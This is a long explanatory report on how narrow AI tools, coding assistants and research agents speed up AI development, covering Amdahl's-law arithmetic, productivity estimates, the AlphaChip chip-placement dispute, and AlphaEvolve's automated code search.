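# Narrow AI tools and autonomous research agents: how each speeds up AI development

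## The work of AI research and the kinds of tool that speed it up

AI research and development, or AI research for short, is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable, from choosing an idea to training a large model on it. AI systems now do part of this work. Some lay out chip components or search for faster versions of a piece of code. Others help programmers write software. The newest kind, research agents, plan and run experiments for hours or days with little supervision. It is hard to say how much these tools speed up AI development as a whole, because each one saves time only on the steps it is used for, and a research project has many steps.

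### How an improvement reaches a model

Much of the work at a frontier company, one that trains the most capable current models, consists of getting improvements into a core model. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's account of how it uses its own agents, outlines a process in which researchers design an improvement, write evaluations to judge it, write the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs during training, and merge the ideas that win into the main training run. A failure at any step can hold up the whole process.

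Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, has broken the job down much further. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) starts from O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American jobs task by task and that economists use to study automation. The O\*NET entry closest to AI researcher begins with the task "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could mean nearly anything. So Epoch AI wrote its own list of over sixty tasks and grouped them into six phases, which OpenAI has since used to sort how its researchers use agents.

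Sparse attention makes a convenient illustration. Attention is the part of a language model that relates each word to the words before it, and its cost climbs steeply as the text gets longer. Sparse attention saves compute (processing capacity) by skipping most of the pairs. Here is how such an idea might travel through the six phases:

1. Decide. A research lead picks sparse attention over several rival ideas and gives it people and chips.
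2. Design. A researcher works out which pairs of words to skip, and what experiment would reveal whether the model has lost anything important.
3. Build. Engineers write the new attention code into the company's existing codebase and prepare the data.
4. Run. The team trains small models and then larger ones, watches the runs, and rescues any that go wrong. Epoch AI also puts the upkeep of the chip clusters here, along with serving finished models to customers.
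5. Analyse. Someone compares the new models with the old ones and works out whether a poor score means a bad idea or a bug.
6. Communicate. A memo goes to the people who choose what enters the next big training run, and the cycle starts again.

The phases of AI research take very different amounts of time. Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. They described forming hypotheses as vital but quick, and said coding and debugging took most of their time. One had spent at least a month just on variants of sparse attention. All eight expected AI to help with engineering first, but they disagreed about how much it would help within five years. One called a 20–50% productivity gain an extremely optimistic upper bound, while two expected agents to be implementing whole experiments from plain-language descriptions.

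Epoch AI also rated each task on its list for how far AI systems already automate it:

| Rating | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful | Everything |
| 1 | Handy now and then for lookups, brainstorming or polishing text | The work, in the same way as before |
| 2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive the task and review everything |
| 3 | Does large chunks under close direction | Make the calls and join the pieces |
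| 4 | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct course and approve |
| 5 | Does the task from end to end | Little or nothing |

The ratings are subjective, and Epoch AI presents the whole list as a first attempt. A more serious problem, which Epoch AI acknowledges, is that nobody knows which of the sixty-odd tasks AI would have to take over before progress sped up dramatically. Some tasks may disappear. For example, AI systems that share information in other ways may not need to write each other memos. An average over the list would also be misleading, because a 5 for writing memos doesn't make up for a 1 for deciding what to work on.

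### Narrow tools, coding assistants and research agents

A narrow tool improves one defined step. A coding assistant suggests or writes code while a programmer directs it. A research agent plans, writes code, runs experiments, reads the results and decides what to do next. The table compares them on four questions. In the table, a "scorer" is a program that grades candidate solutions automatically, so that a search can try thousands of them without a person looking at each.

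| | Narrow tool | Coding assistant | Research agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much of the work does it cover? | One step, such as placing the blocks of a chip | Mostly the Build phase | Several phases in a row, from designing an experiment to reading its results |
| Who sets the goal? | Engineers, who fix both the problem and the measure of success | The programmer, piece by piece | A person sets the overall task and the agent sets the steps |
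| How long does it run unsupervised? | Minutes to days, inside a fixed search | Seconds to minutes | Hours or days |
| Who checks the result? | A scorer, then the engineers | The programmer | The agent as it goes, then a scorer or a person |

Running time alone does little to distinguish narrow tools from research agents. A chip optimiser can run for longer than many agents, but it works only on the problem its engineers gave it. The choice of goal matters more, and OpenAI's own targets differ in who makes that choice. The company announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that works under human direction and can handle clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take an experienced researcher days. Its next target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, would set its own research questions and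 need less human supervision, as Fortune (2026) reported. Both would count as research agents, but they differ in how much of the Decide phase is left to people.

When an AI system does the rest of the work, people spend a lot of their time checking it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes several metrics, including one that uses software to log how researchers divide their day, with separate entries for prompting AI systems, reviewing their output and debugging it. A shift in hours from doing research to directing and reviewing AI is good evidence of automation, and the hours spent on review also show how much oversight people still exercise.

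All four questions have answers that overlap. The same language model can work as an assistant, with a programmer reading every change, or as an agent left to run overnight. An agent can also build and use a narrow tool, for example by writing a scorer and starting a search. Some systems are hard to classify. AI companies use language models as judges, to filter training data or grade solutions, on a scale that no human staff could match. Such a judge has a narrow task but works with hardly any supervision. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) draws no clean line even between AI that helps researchers and AI that replaces them, because real workflows mix the two. It cites a company employee who described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new practice environments for training future models, far more than one person could have built. That work could be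 described as using an assistant or as supervising an agent.

### From one faster task to faster progress

A task speedup is how many times faster one kind of task goes with AI than without it. The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI capabilities as a whole advance because AI is helping with the research. People often confuse the two. One successful machine learning researcher told Toner and colleagues that, on well-chosen tasks, AI models could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. If "hours" means three, the task speedup is six. The progress multiplier could still be close to one if such tasks make up only a small part of the work.

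The standard way to get from one number to the other comes from computer design. Amdahl (1967) doubted that using many processors together would make computers vastly faster. About 40% of the instructions in production runs were for data housekeeping, which seemed to be sequential, so extra processors could not share the work. A special-purpose machine might halve that overhead, but was unlikely to cut it to a third. On those figures, the overhead alone would limit the speedup to five to seven times, no matter how many processors were added. The paper contains no equations, but its argument is easy to write as one.

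Let the whole job take one unit of time. A share *f* of it consists of work that AI speeds up, and the remaining 1 − *f* goes on as before. If AI makes the first part *s* times faster, that part now takes *f*/*s*, and the whole job takes (1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*. The overall speedup *S* is the old time divided by the new:

$$S = \frac{1}{(1 - f) + f/s}$$

If coding is 30% of the work and AI doubles its speed, the job takes 0.70 + 0.15 = 0.85 of the old time, and *S* is 1.18. If AI made coding instantaneous, the job would still take 0.70 of the old time, and *S* would be 1.43, the most any coding tool could deliver in this example. The next table gives *S* for some other cases.

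| Share of the work sped up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 1.98 | 9.2 | 100 |

In the top row, better tools soon make little difference. Going from ten times as fast to infinitely fast speeds up the whole job by only a few per cent. To make the whole job ten times faster, AI has to cover at least 90% of it. At exactly 90%, the covered part would have to take no time at all, and at 95% it would have to go 19 times faster. The work that remains after the easy parts have sped up is the bottleneck, which limits the speed of the whole job.

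### Where the formula breaks down

Amdahl's formula holds for a fixed job whose steps follow one another. Research is rarely like that, and the departures push in both directions.

Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, challenged the assumption of a fixed job. In three physics and engineering programs at Sandia National Laboratories, only 0.4 to 0.8% of the work was sequential. Amdahl's formula would allow speedups of about 110 to 200 on 1,024 processors, but Gustafson's group got 1,016 to 1,021. They gave the bigger machine a bigger problem, with a finer grid or more time steps, and the sequential part hardly grew. Gustafson argued that because people use bigger machines to solve bigger problems, they should measure speedup on problems that grow with the machine.

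However, a speedup measured on the bigger problem includes work that nobody would have attempted on the slower machine. METR (2026), a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, applies this point to AI and productivity in a note on how people shift their time between tasks. Suppose an engineer spends four hours a day writing documents and four writing pull requests (packaged code changes), and each document or pull request takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request. The old day's work now takes six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%, which is what Amdahl's formula gives for *f* = 0.5 and *s* = 2. But the engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, and now produces four documents and eight pull requests. That would have taken twelve hours without AI, so the gain is 50%.

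If the engineer divides the time sensibly, the true gain in value lies between the gain on the old tasks and the gain on the new ones. Where it lies depends on how well extra pull requests make up for missing documents. If the value of the day's work is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, it rises by 41%. The three figures move further apart as the tools improve. When a pull request that used to take five hours takes one, METR's figures are 67% for the old tasks, 124% for value and 200% for the new tasks. Amdahl's formula therefore underestimates the gain for people who can rearrange their work, and counting how long today's output would have taken without AI overestimates it.

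Time savings can greatly exaggerate the value that AI adds. The exaggeration is greatest for what Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, call "Cadillac tasks", which people take on only because AI has made them quick. One of the two researchers began building personal apps once an AI coding agent could produce a working program in one go. The agent cut months of work to minutes, but he had never built such apps before, which suggests they weren't worth much to him. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported gain in the value of the work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. These are self-reports from a convenience sample, and METR suspects they are too high. Still, the reported gain in value is smaller than the gain in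 speed, as the theory predicts.

Figures from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, show how much Amdahl's assumption of a fixed mix of tasks matters. Its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, considered what this implies if coding used to take half of a researcher's time. If the mix had stayed fixed and the other half of the work had not sped up, even instant coding would only have doubled researchers' output of everything, including code. Anthropic's researchers must therefore have changed the mix, which leaves open how valuable the extra code was.

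Kwa's simplest model treats research output as the amount of code raised to the power β, multiplied by the amount of everything else raised to the power 1 − β, where β is the share of time spent on coding before AI. If β is one half and the amount of code grows eightfold, output rises by the square root of eight, or about 2.8 times, well above Amdahl's ceiling of 2. The result changes little when Kwa varies how easily code can substitute for other work. Measurement errors could affect it more, because AI may write wordier code and researchers may be producing a good deal of code they hardly need. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. These multipliers apply to a researcher's output, but progress also depends on compute. Under one weighting of the two that Kwa considers, a 2.8-fold gain in researchers' output makes overall progress about 1.8 times as fast.

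Automating one task can also make the remaining tasks slower. *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026), a short Marginal Revolution post, gives the example of a programmer who spends half the time coding and half debugging. If AI takes over the coding, the work should go up to twice as fast by Amdahl's formula. But people debug their own code more easily than somebody else's, and if debugging the AI's code takes twice as long, the whole gain is lost. The formula assumes that the rest of the job takes as long as before, which is often untrue in research.

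How much a tool speeds up research also depends on which tasks overlap. Suppose a training run takes five days, and the researcher spends three of them writing the next experiment. A tool that halves the writing time doesn't produce the next result any sooner, because the run is still going. If the writing took ten days, the same tool would save five days. Adding up hours of labour can't distinguish these cases. It also leaves out the benefit of choosing a better experiment, which can save a team from running four mediocre ones.

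The formula is still a useful first check on large claims. If someone infers a tenfold speedup of AI development from a tenfold speedup on one kind of task, the formula shows how much of the work the tool would have to cover, or how thoroughly researchers would have to reorganise their work around it.

### Two views of where this leads

Experts who accept this arithmetic still disagree about what comes next. Toner and colleagues wrote *When AI Builds AI* after a private day-and-a-half workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025. The participants came from frontier AI companies, government, academia and civil society.

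Some observers see AI in research as an extension of ordinary software tools, like the move from machine code to modern programming languages or from paper accounts to spreadsheets. Those changes made people faster and left them in charge. Others see the early stages of full automation, in which AI systems run the entire research process. That idea goes back at least to the computer scientist I. J. Good, who wrote in 1964 that the first smarter-than-human machine would cause an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind.

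Toner and colleagues concluded that participants kept talking past one another because they had different pictures of how automation proceeds. In the most dramatic picture, AI begins by automating a small fraction of the work and adds perhaps 20% to productivity. Better AI then automates a larger fraction, and the boost grows to 10 times, then 100, then 1,000, as each bottleneck is overcome soon after it appears. In a variant, automation grows in the same way, but each round of research yields too little improvement to drive the next, and capabilities level off early.

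In the other two pictures, people remain central. The first applies Amdahl's law to a whole field. AI writes the code and runs the experiments but can't come up with new research programmes or operate data centres, so those activities limit how fast the field moves. In the second, which Toner and colleagues call the expanding pie, progress keeps requiring new kinds of contribution that AI can't yet make, so research may move very fast and still need people.

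Much of the dispute is over whether the tasks AI has already automated resemble the ones that remain. If they do, the growing share of automated work is a trend that can be extrapolated, and each gain brings automation of the rest closer. If AI has instead been automating the tasks that are easiest to specify and grade, rapid progress through them only means that progress will stall sooner. Both sides can fit unfavorable evidence into their view. The example from the workshop was that models of the time had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard. One side could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, and the other as a flaw in the software around the model that better tooling would soon fix. Toner and colleagues concluded that data on automation might not settle the dispute in advance, and that an explosion may be hard either to detect early or to rule out.

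They did suggest watching how quickly AI progresses through a series of research skills, from software and hardware engineering to conducting experiments, then proposing them, and finally setting a research direction. Full automation would need the later skills, and evidence of those may come late, so the time AI takes to master the earlier ones could serve as an early signal. They also suggested watching whether researchers whose tasks AI takes over keep finding new ones that only people can do, as the expanding pie idea predicts.

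This report calls a speedup marginal if it raises the overall pace of AI progress by between a few per cent and a few tens of per cent, and transformative if it multiplies the pace several-fold or more. (Epoch AI also uses "marginal", for rating 1 on its scale, but to describe AI's part in a single task.) There is no agreed boundary between the two. The workshop's figure of 20% is clearly marginal and its figure of 10 times is clearly transformative, while a doubling, which Anthropic uses as a threshold in its risk assessments, falls in between. If the mix of work stays fixed, AI must cover at least half of the job to double the pace, and at least two-thirds to triple it.

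## Reinforcement learning for chip layout

AlphaChip is a narrow AI tool that Google uses to arrange the large blocks of a computer chip. Since 2020, Google has used its layouts in Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the chips on which the company trains and runs its AI models. AlphaChip is therefore an early case of AI improving the hardware that later AI depends on. It has caused a long and bitter dispute. Critics say older software does the job better with much less computing power, and AlphaChip's creators say the critics didn't run the method properly.

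### What macro placement is

A netlist lists a chip's parts and the wires, called nets, that connect them. Most of the parts are standard cells, tiny circuits that carry out simple logical operations, and a large chip has millions of them. The rest are macros, which are far bigger and include memories and whole processor cores. Macro placement means choosing where each macro goes on the chip. Other software then fits the standard cells around the macros and routes the wires.

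The positions matter because signals take time and energy to travel. If a processor core sits far from the memory it reads, the long wires between them slow the chip down and use more power. But packing connected parts tightly together can leave too little room for the wires, and moving a part to shorten one connection often lengthens another.

There are about 10^298 ways to place 100 macros on a grid of 1,000 cells if each macro fills one cell. Finding the best layout is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that always does this for a large chip in a practical amount of time.

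Judging even a single layout is slow, because its quality can be measured only after software has placed the standard cells, routed every wire and calculated the chip's power, performance and area (PPA). A search that tries many thousands of layouts therefore needs a fast way to estimate the result. Part of the dispute over AlphaChip is about how good its estimate is.

### How AlphaChip lays out a chip

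Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues introduced the method in a 2020 preprint and published it in *Nature* in 2021 as *A Graph Placement Methodology for Fast Chip Design*. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, the 2024 post that gave the system its name, likens the task to a game in which the network places components on an empty grid one at a time and receives a score at the end.

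Google released code for the method in January 2022. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, reconstructed the parts that the code and the *Nature* paper had left unclear. The process goes like this:

1. Simplify the netlist. Software divides the chip into a grid and groups the standard cells into clusters. In Google's version of Ariane, an open-source processor that both sides use as a test, about 83,000 standard cells become 799 clusters, alongside 133 macros. The result is a graph, with macros, clusters and the chip's input and output ports as nodes and the wires between them as edges.
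2. Encode the graph. A graph neural network keeps a list of numbers for each node. It computes a similar list for each edge from the two nodes at its ends, then updates each node with the average of its edges. After several rounds, a node's numbers also carry information about parts several connections away.
3. Place a macro. The network gives every grid cell a probability, and the program picks a cell according to those probabilities. It centres the macro there and goes on to the next one until none are left.
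4. Add the clusters. A simple physical simulation pulls connected parts together and pushes overlapping ones apart.
5. Score the layout and learn from it. The reward is the negative of a cost, so a cheaper layout earns more. Training then makes the choices that led to good layouts more likely, and the program starts again with an empty grid.

The cost is a weighted sum of three terms:

$$\text{cost} = W + \gamma D + \lambda C$$

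*W* is wirelength. For each net, the program takes half the perimeter of the smallest rectangle that contains all the net's connection points. It then averages these values over all nets and scales the result to the size of the chip. *D* is density, the average fullness of the most crowded 10% of grid cells. *C* is congestion, an estimate of how much of the wiring space the layout uses, averaged over the worst 5% of values.

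Cheng and colleagues set both weights, γ and λ, to 0.5 on the advice of Google engineers. Google's reference layout of Ariane has *W* = 0.098, *D* = 0.511 and *C* = 0.868, which gives a cost of 0.098 + 0.256 + 0.434, or about 0.79. Wirelength contributes only an eighth of that. The *Nature* paper gave both weights as 0.01, which would make wirelength almost 90% of the same layout's cost. Unless the paper scaled its three terms differently, the two settings favour quite different layouts.

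A network with random starting parameters has to learn placement from scratch on every chip. Google therefore pre-trained its network on 20 TPU blocks before using it on a new one. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) reported in *That Chip Has Sailed* that on Ariane, an untrained network took 48 hours to approach the result a pre-trained one reached in six. Pre-training itself took 48 hours, but Google could reuse the pre-trained network on many blocks.

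The *Nature* paper claimed that its method produced layouts in under six hours that were at least as good as those of human experts. Google DeepMind says the same work takes people weeks or months. Google used ten AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, which it taped out (sent to the factory as a finished design) in August 2020. The v5p followed in September 2021 with 15, and Trillium in October 2022 with 25. Google also used seven in Axion, its general-purpose data-centre processor, and the chip company MediaTek extended the method for its own products. According to Goldie and colleagues, earning the TPU engineers' trust took a long time, even after AlphaChip was outscoring human experts, because the engineers had to avoid unnecessary risks.

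### Whether it beats older methods

The *Nature* paper compared AlphaChip with human experts, with an academic program called RePlAce, and with simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s. Annealing starts from a layout and makes random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps the changes that improve the layout and occasionally one that makes it worse, which helps it escape from a poor arrangement. It accepts fewer bad changes as the run goes on, and it carries over nothing it has learned from one chip to the next.

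Comparing a method with a badly tuned annealer can make the method look better than it is. *Stronger Baselines*, a 2022 manuscript by some Google researchers, said that a properly implemented annealer outperformed the *Nature* method. Goldie and colleagues say that an independent committee at Google found that the experiments didn't support this claim and declined to publish the manuscript. The 2023 assessment by Cheng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, also favoured annealing and human experts over the *Nature* method.

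Goldie and colleagues replied that this test had crippled their method, and gave four main reasons. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, by Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, responds to those reasons with a new comparison that includes work up to November 2025.

| Objection to the 2023 test | What Cheng and colleagues changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| It left out pre-training, the method's main advantage | They used the pre-trained model that Google released in August 2024, and also pre-trained their own | Google's model beat theirs. Pre-training gave no clear gain in speed on Ariane, but rescued a circuit with 532 macros on which training from scratch had failed |
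| It used too little compute: 26 programs collecting experience instead of 512, and 8 graphics processors (GPUs) instead of 16 | They used 256 programs, kept the 8 GPUs and allowed longer runs | On Google's version of Ariane they got a lower cost than Google's own reference result |
| It stopped training before the network had finished learning | They doubled training from 200 to 400 iterations and repeated runs that failed | Some runs on large circuits still failed |
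| Its circuits used old 45- and 12-nanometre technology | They added 7-nanometre circuits, including Google's version of Ariane | Annealing still had the lower cost on most of them |

A mishandled test is unlikely to explain why annealing beat Google's method on Google's version of Ariane. Using Google's pre-trained model, Cheng and colleagues reached a cost of 0.761, which is better than the 0.787 of Google's reference because lower costs are better. Annealing reached 0.750 on the same circuit, with wires 14% shorter. It took 11 hours instead of 55 and needed no GPUs.

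They had also improved the annealer. The new version runs 80 searches in parallel and pauses nine times to replace the worse layouts with copies of the best eight, a 1994 technique called "go-with-the-winners". It lowered the value being minimized by up to 26% compared with their 2023 annealer, using a quarter as many processors.

Results were more mixed across the main nine tests, which combined three circuits with three manufacturing technologies. Annealing had a lower cost than Google's pre-trained model in six tests and shorter final wires in seven. But the pre-trained model had better overall timing in more than half, which may matter more than wirelength to a designer with a tight speed target. Human experts beat the pre-trained model in five of the six tests on the two larger circuits.

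AlphaChip was also by far the most expensive option. At the cloud prices Cheng and colleagues quote, the pre-trained model's 64-hour run on one of the larger circuits would cost about $2,100, and the annealer's 11-hour run about $36. A commercial placer from Cadence, a chip-design software company, finished in 20 minutes. The human experts took less than 12 hours per circuit.

Those last two times matter for the claim that AlphaChip saves weeks or months. People may take that long to lay out TPU blocks, since a commercial chip has to meet many requirements that a test circuit doesn't. But the time saved depends on what the company would otherwise have done, and a company that already runs a commercial placer would save no placement time on circuits like these by switching to AlphaChip.

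Goldie and colleagues also object to the commercial comparison. They say the tool is closed software released years after their paper, and might even have built on their work. Cheng and colleagues addressed the objection about timing by running the tool's 2019 version on a 7-nanometre Ariane. Its final wires were 13% shorter than those from Google's pre-trained model, though its circuit timing was somewhat worse. Google has contrary evidence from a May 2020 study in which engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks without knowing which method had produced them, and seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool on 13 blocks and lost on 4, and beat another on 15 and lost on 1, with ties on the rest. Licence terms prevent Google from publishing the full comparison.

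### The starting positions and the scorer

One early criticism of AlphaChip has not held up. In 2023 Cheng and colleagues noticed that Google's code takes as input a rough position for every cell, produced by another program. Their tests suggested that these positions could shorten the final wires by up to 10%, which would mean that some of AlphaChip's success came from the other program. Goldie and colleagues answered that the positions only helped to balance the clusters, and that leaving them out made no real difference on a TPU block. The updated assessment also found very similar results with and without them on a 7-nanometre Ariane.

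The criticism of the scorer has held up better. Cheng and colleagues took 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane with good scores and carried each through to a finished design. They then compared the layouts' ranking by score with their ranking on each final measure, using a rank correlation that is 1 when the rankings match and near 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.40 for wirelength, 0.32 for power and less than 0.1 for both measures of timing.

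Goldie and colleagues had already responded to an earlier version of this study. They pointed out that the correlations were weak but mostly positive, and that language models also learn from a noisy signal when trained to predict the next word. They objected that the study looked only at low-cost layouts, which excluded most of their own results. This last objection is partly fair, because any scorer has more trouble ranking layouts that are nearly equal. But a good search has to choose among low-cost layouts, and for those the cost is almost no help in predicting timing.

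The problem extends beyond AlphaChip. ChiPBench, a benchmark presented at NeurIPS 2025, evaluated six AI placement methods on 20 circuits, including processors and microcontrollers, by measuring the final power, performance and area of their layouts. It found that a method could lead on intermediate scores and still produce an unsatisfactory chip. Intermediate scores alone are therefore not enough to show that a placement method makes better chips.

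### Misconduct claims and private data

In a 2024 meta-analysis in *Communications of the ACM*, chip-design researcher Igor Markov drew on the 2023 assessment and the unpublished Google manuscript, and accused the *Nature* team of cherry-picking, misreporting and irreproducible research. He also suggested that Google might have used inferior layouts in its TPUs to support the *Nature* paper.

Goldie and colleagues deny all of this. They say Markov co-wrote the manuscript without disclosing this in the meta-analysis, and held a senior job at Synopsys, which sells competing tools. They also consider it absurd that Google would compromise a multi-billion-dollar chip programme for a research paper. *Nature* investigated the concerns, put the paper through a second peer review, and in 2024 published an addendum that left its results unchanged. That outcome is strong evidence against the charge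 of misconduct, but it doesn't show which placer a designer should use.

Researchers outside Google can't settle some of the technical questions. The TPU blocks are trade secrets, so nobody else can check how AlphaChip's layouts compared with those of Google's engineers or of commercial tools. Google released the pre-trained model without the 20 blocks it was trained on. Cheng and colleagues therefore had to make their own training sets from shifted and mirrored copies of a circuit, which are much less varied than 20 different blocks. Even Google's public version of Ariane lacks the timing and layout information needed for a full design, so the comparison on it covers only placement cost and estimated wirelength.

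Secrecy affects the other side as well. The 12-nanometre technology belongs to the manufacturer GlobalFoundries, so Cheng and colleagues could publish those results only as ratios. Goldie and colleagues say they asked more than ten times for the 45-nanometre netlists behind the 2023 results and never received them. The San Diego group says all its data and scripts are now public.

The two sides' main findings are compatible. On public circuits, there is little reason to choose AlphaChip over a well-tuned annealer or a good commercial tool. AlphaChip may still have given Google better layouts for TPU blocks similar to those it was trained on.

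### Language models as circuit designers

AlphaChip works on a chip after engineers have designed its circuits. General language models can work on the circuits themselves. Engineers describe a circuit in a hardware language such as SystemVerilog, and other software turns the description into a netlist. A language model can rewrite this description in the same way as any other code. (Google's AlphaEvolve, which the next section covers, has contributed a change of this kind to a TPU.)

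OpenAI published its own account of such work in November 2026. It covers Jalapeño, the company's first custom chip for running AI models, as well as designs from the chipmaker AMD and some open-source processors. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) summarised the results in *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026). OpenAI began using its models on Jalapeño in early 2025. In one case, a model redesigned a multiplier to take up about 15% less area and finish in one clock cycle instead of two. OpenAI estimates that, overall, the models' changes shrank the logic of the chip's vector unit by about 13% and that of its matrix unit by about 10%. Tests on the manufactured chip confirmed the improvements.

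For AMD, the models rewrote circuit descriptions for important blocks of a flagship GPU that AMD's engineers had already optimised heavily. OpenAI reported gains of up to 14% in PPA (power, performance and area) on individual blocks, but *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* (Ferreira, 2026) applied the figure to the whole GPU. Because PPA also counts savings in power and area, the figure doesn't mean that those blocks became 14% faster. Gains on blocks of a future AMD processor were single-digit percentages.

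OpenAI says the GPU work took less than five months, compared with about a year normally, which is a speedup of at least 2.4 times for optimising these blocks. People still decided what would go into a product. AMD put some of the changes into a design it had recently sent for manufacture and added others to its production files for later versions. AMD also validated the processor results.

Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, reported that OpenAI had developed Jalapeño in half the typical time. If AI alone were responsible, it must have affected at least half of the work, far more than placement. But the comparison is with a typical project, so the figure also includes the effects of anything else OpenAI's team did differently.

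### From a better chip to a better model

Suppose, for illustration, that designing a chip takes 100 weeks and that placement takes 6 of them. A tool that made placement instant would cut the design time to 94 weeks. By Amdahl's formula, the speedup is 100/94, or about 6%. If manufacturing the chip, installing it and training a model on it take another 70 weeks, the total time from the start of the design to the finished model falls from 170 weeks to 164, a speedup of less than 4%.

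Improving a chip's design can matter more than finishing it sooner, but a saving in some of the chip's units is a smaller saving for the whole chip. Suppose that the vector and matrix units take up 40% of a chip's area. Making them 10 to 13% smaller would free only 4 to 5% of the chip. Designers could use this space for more arithmetic units, but those would help only if memory could supply them with data fast enough.

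Several slow steps remain between the improved design and a better AI model. The first is verification, in which engineers check that the circuit meets its specification before they pay to have it made. AlphaChip barely changes this work. A language model that rewrites circuits can add to it, because someone must check that a smaller multiplier, for example, still multiplies correctly. Software can do part of that checking.

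Manufacturing and testing take longer. Google taped out Trillium in October 2022 and announced it 19 months later, in May 2024. In November 2024 it was still Google's latest public TPU, so the newest AlphaChip layouts that customers could use were more than two years old.

The chips then have to be installed in data centres. OpenAI (2025) announced in October 2025 that it would install six gigawatts of AMD GPUs, starting with the first gigawatt in the second half of 2026. AMD was still giving that date at its 2026 developer event. Even if the work stayed on schedule, the first installations would come at least nine months after the agreement, for a product that AMD was already developing. The GPU designs that OpenAI's models improved in 2026 still have to go through most of this process. Training a large model on the installed chips can then take months more.

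A long delay doesn't necessarily slow progress. Chip companies work on several generations at once, so if AI improves each generation by 5%, the gains start late but keep arriving. The delay matters more for feedback. If the first model trained on an AI-improved chip appears two years after the improvement, AI can benefit from its own hardware work only about once every two years. Software improvements can take effect much sooner, because engineers can install faster code on the chips they already have.

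## Automated search for faster code and training settings

Several AI systems now search automatically for faster code and better training settings, all using the same loop. A language model proposes a change to a program, and a scorer runs the new version and measures its performance. The system stores the good versions, picks one as the next starting point, and prompts the model for another change.

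People have been evolving programs this way for decades, but the older systems altered code using handwritten rules. A language model trained on a great deal of code can propose changes that a programmer might try. It also makes mistakes, so the scorer runs each change to check whether it helps.

### How AlphaEvolve works

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, the best-known system of this kind, in May 2025. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how it improved the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while many of its processors are idle, and no further job can then use them. To avoid this, the scheduler gives each suitable machine a priority score for every new job. The engineers marked that scoring function as the part AlphaEvolve could change. They also supplied a scorer, in this case a simulator built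 on past workloads. Each round of the search then had five steps:

1. Sample. AlphaEvolve takes an earlier version of the function from its database, plus a few others for inspiration.
2. Prompt. It combines their code and scores with instructions and any background the engineers have provided.
3. Propose. A Gemini model rewrites particular lines. The 2025 system used a fast model to produce many candidates and a stronger one for occasional better ideas.
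4. Score. The new version runs on small or easy tests first, and goes on to harder ones only if it does well.
5. Store. The new version and its scores go into the database, where later rounds can build on them.

The winning function was very short. Let *c* be the fraction of a machine's free processor capacity that a job needs, and *m* the fraction of its free memory. Then

$$\text{priority} = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

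The last two terms have the smallest sum when *c* and *m* are equal, so the function favours machines on which the job would use up both resources evenly. If a job needs 20% of each on one machine, the priority is −2.4. If it needs 40% of the processors and 10% of the memory on another, the priority is −4.75, so the scheduler chooses the first machine. Google tested the function on recent workloads that it hadn't used in the search, then installed it across its whole fleet. On average, the function recovers 0.7% of the fleet's computing capacity.

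A search that always builds on the current best program can get stuck because every new candidate resembles the last. AlphaEvolve therefore keeps separate populations of programs, called islands, and occasionally copies good programs from one to another, as *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) explains.

Novikov and colleagues also tested which parts of AlphaEvolve mattered by removing them. Results got worse on both test problems when the model started from the same program every time. On one of the problems, results also got worse when a single small model replaced the usual mix. A better Gemini should therefore improve AlphaEvolve, whereas its predecessor, FunSearch, gained nothing from larger models. FunSearch could evolve only one function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of model outputs, while AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines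 and needs thousands of outputs.

### What AlphaEvolve saved at Google

AlphaEvolve has also sped up the training of Gemini. A kernel is a small program that carries out one heavy operation on a chip, such as multiplying two matrices. To multiply large matrices, a kernel splits them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and the chip. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule that picks the tile size, scoring each candidate by its running time on real TPUs. Its rule made an important kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule, and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. By Amdahl's formula, that kernel must have taken only about 5% of the training time.

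The search took days, whereas kernel engineers had needed several months. That made the task perhaps 30 or more times faster and freed the engineers for other work, but the training run became only 1% shorter.

Two other results from 2025 did less for training. AlphaEvolve sped up a version of FlashAttention, a widely used attention kernel, by 32%, but for a model that was already serving users. It also removed unnecessary bits from a TPU arithmetic circuit, though Google's chip-design software independently found the same redundancy at a later stage.

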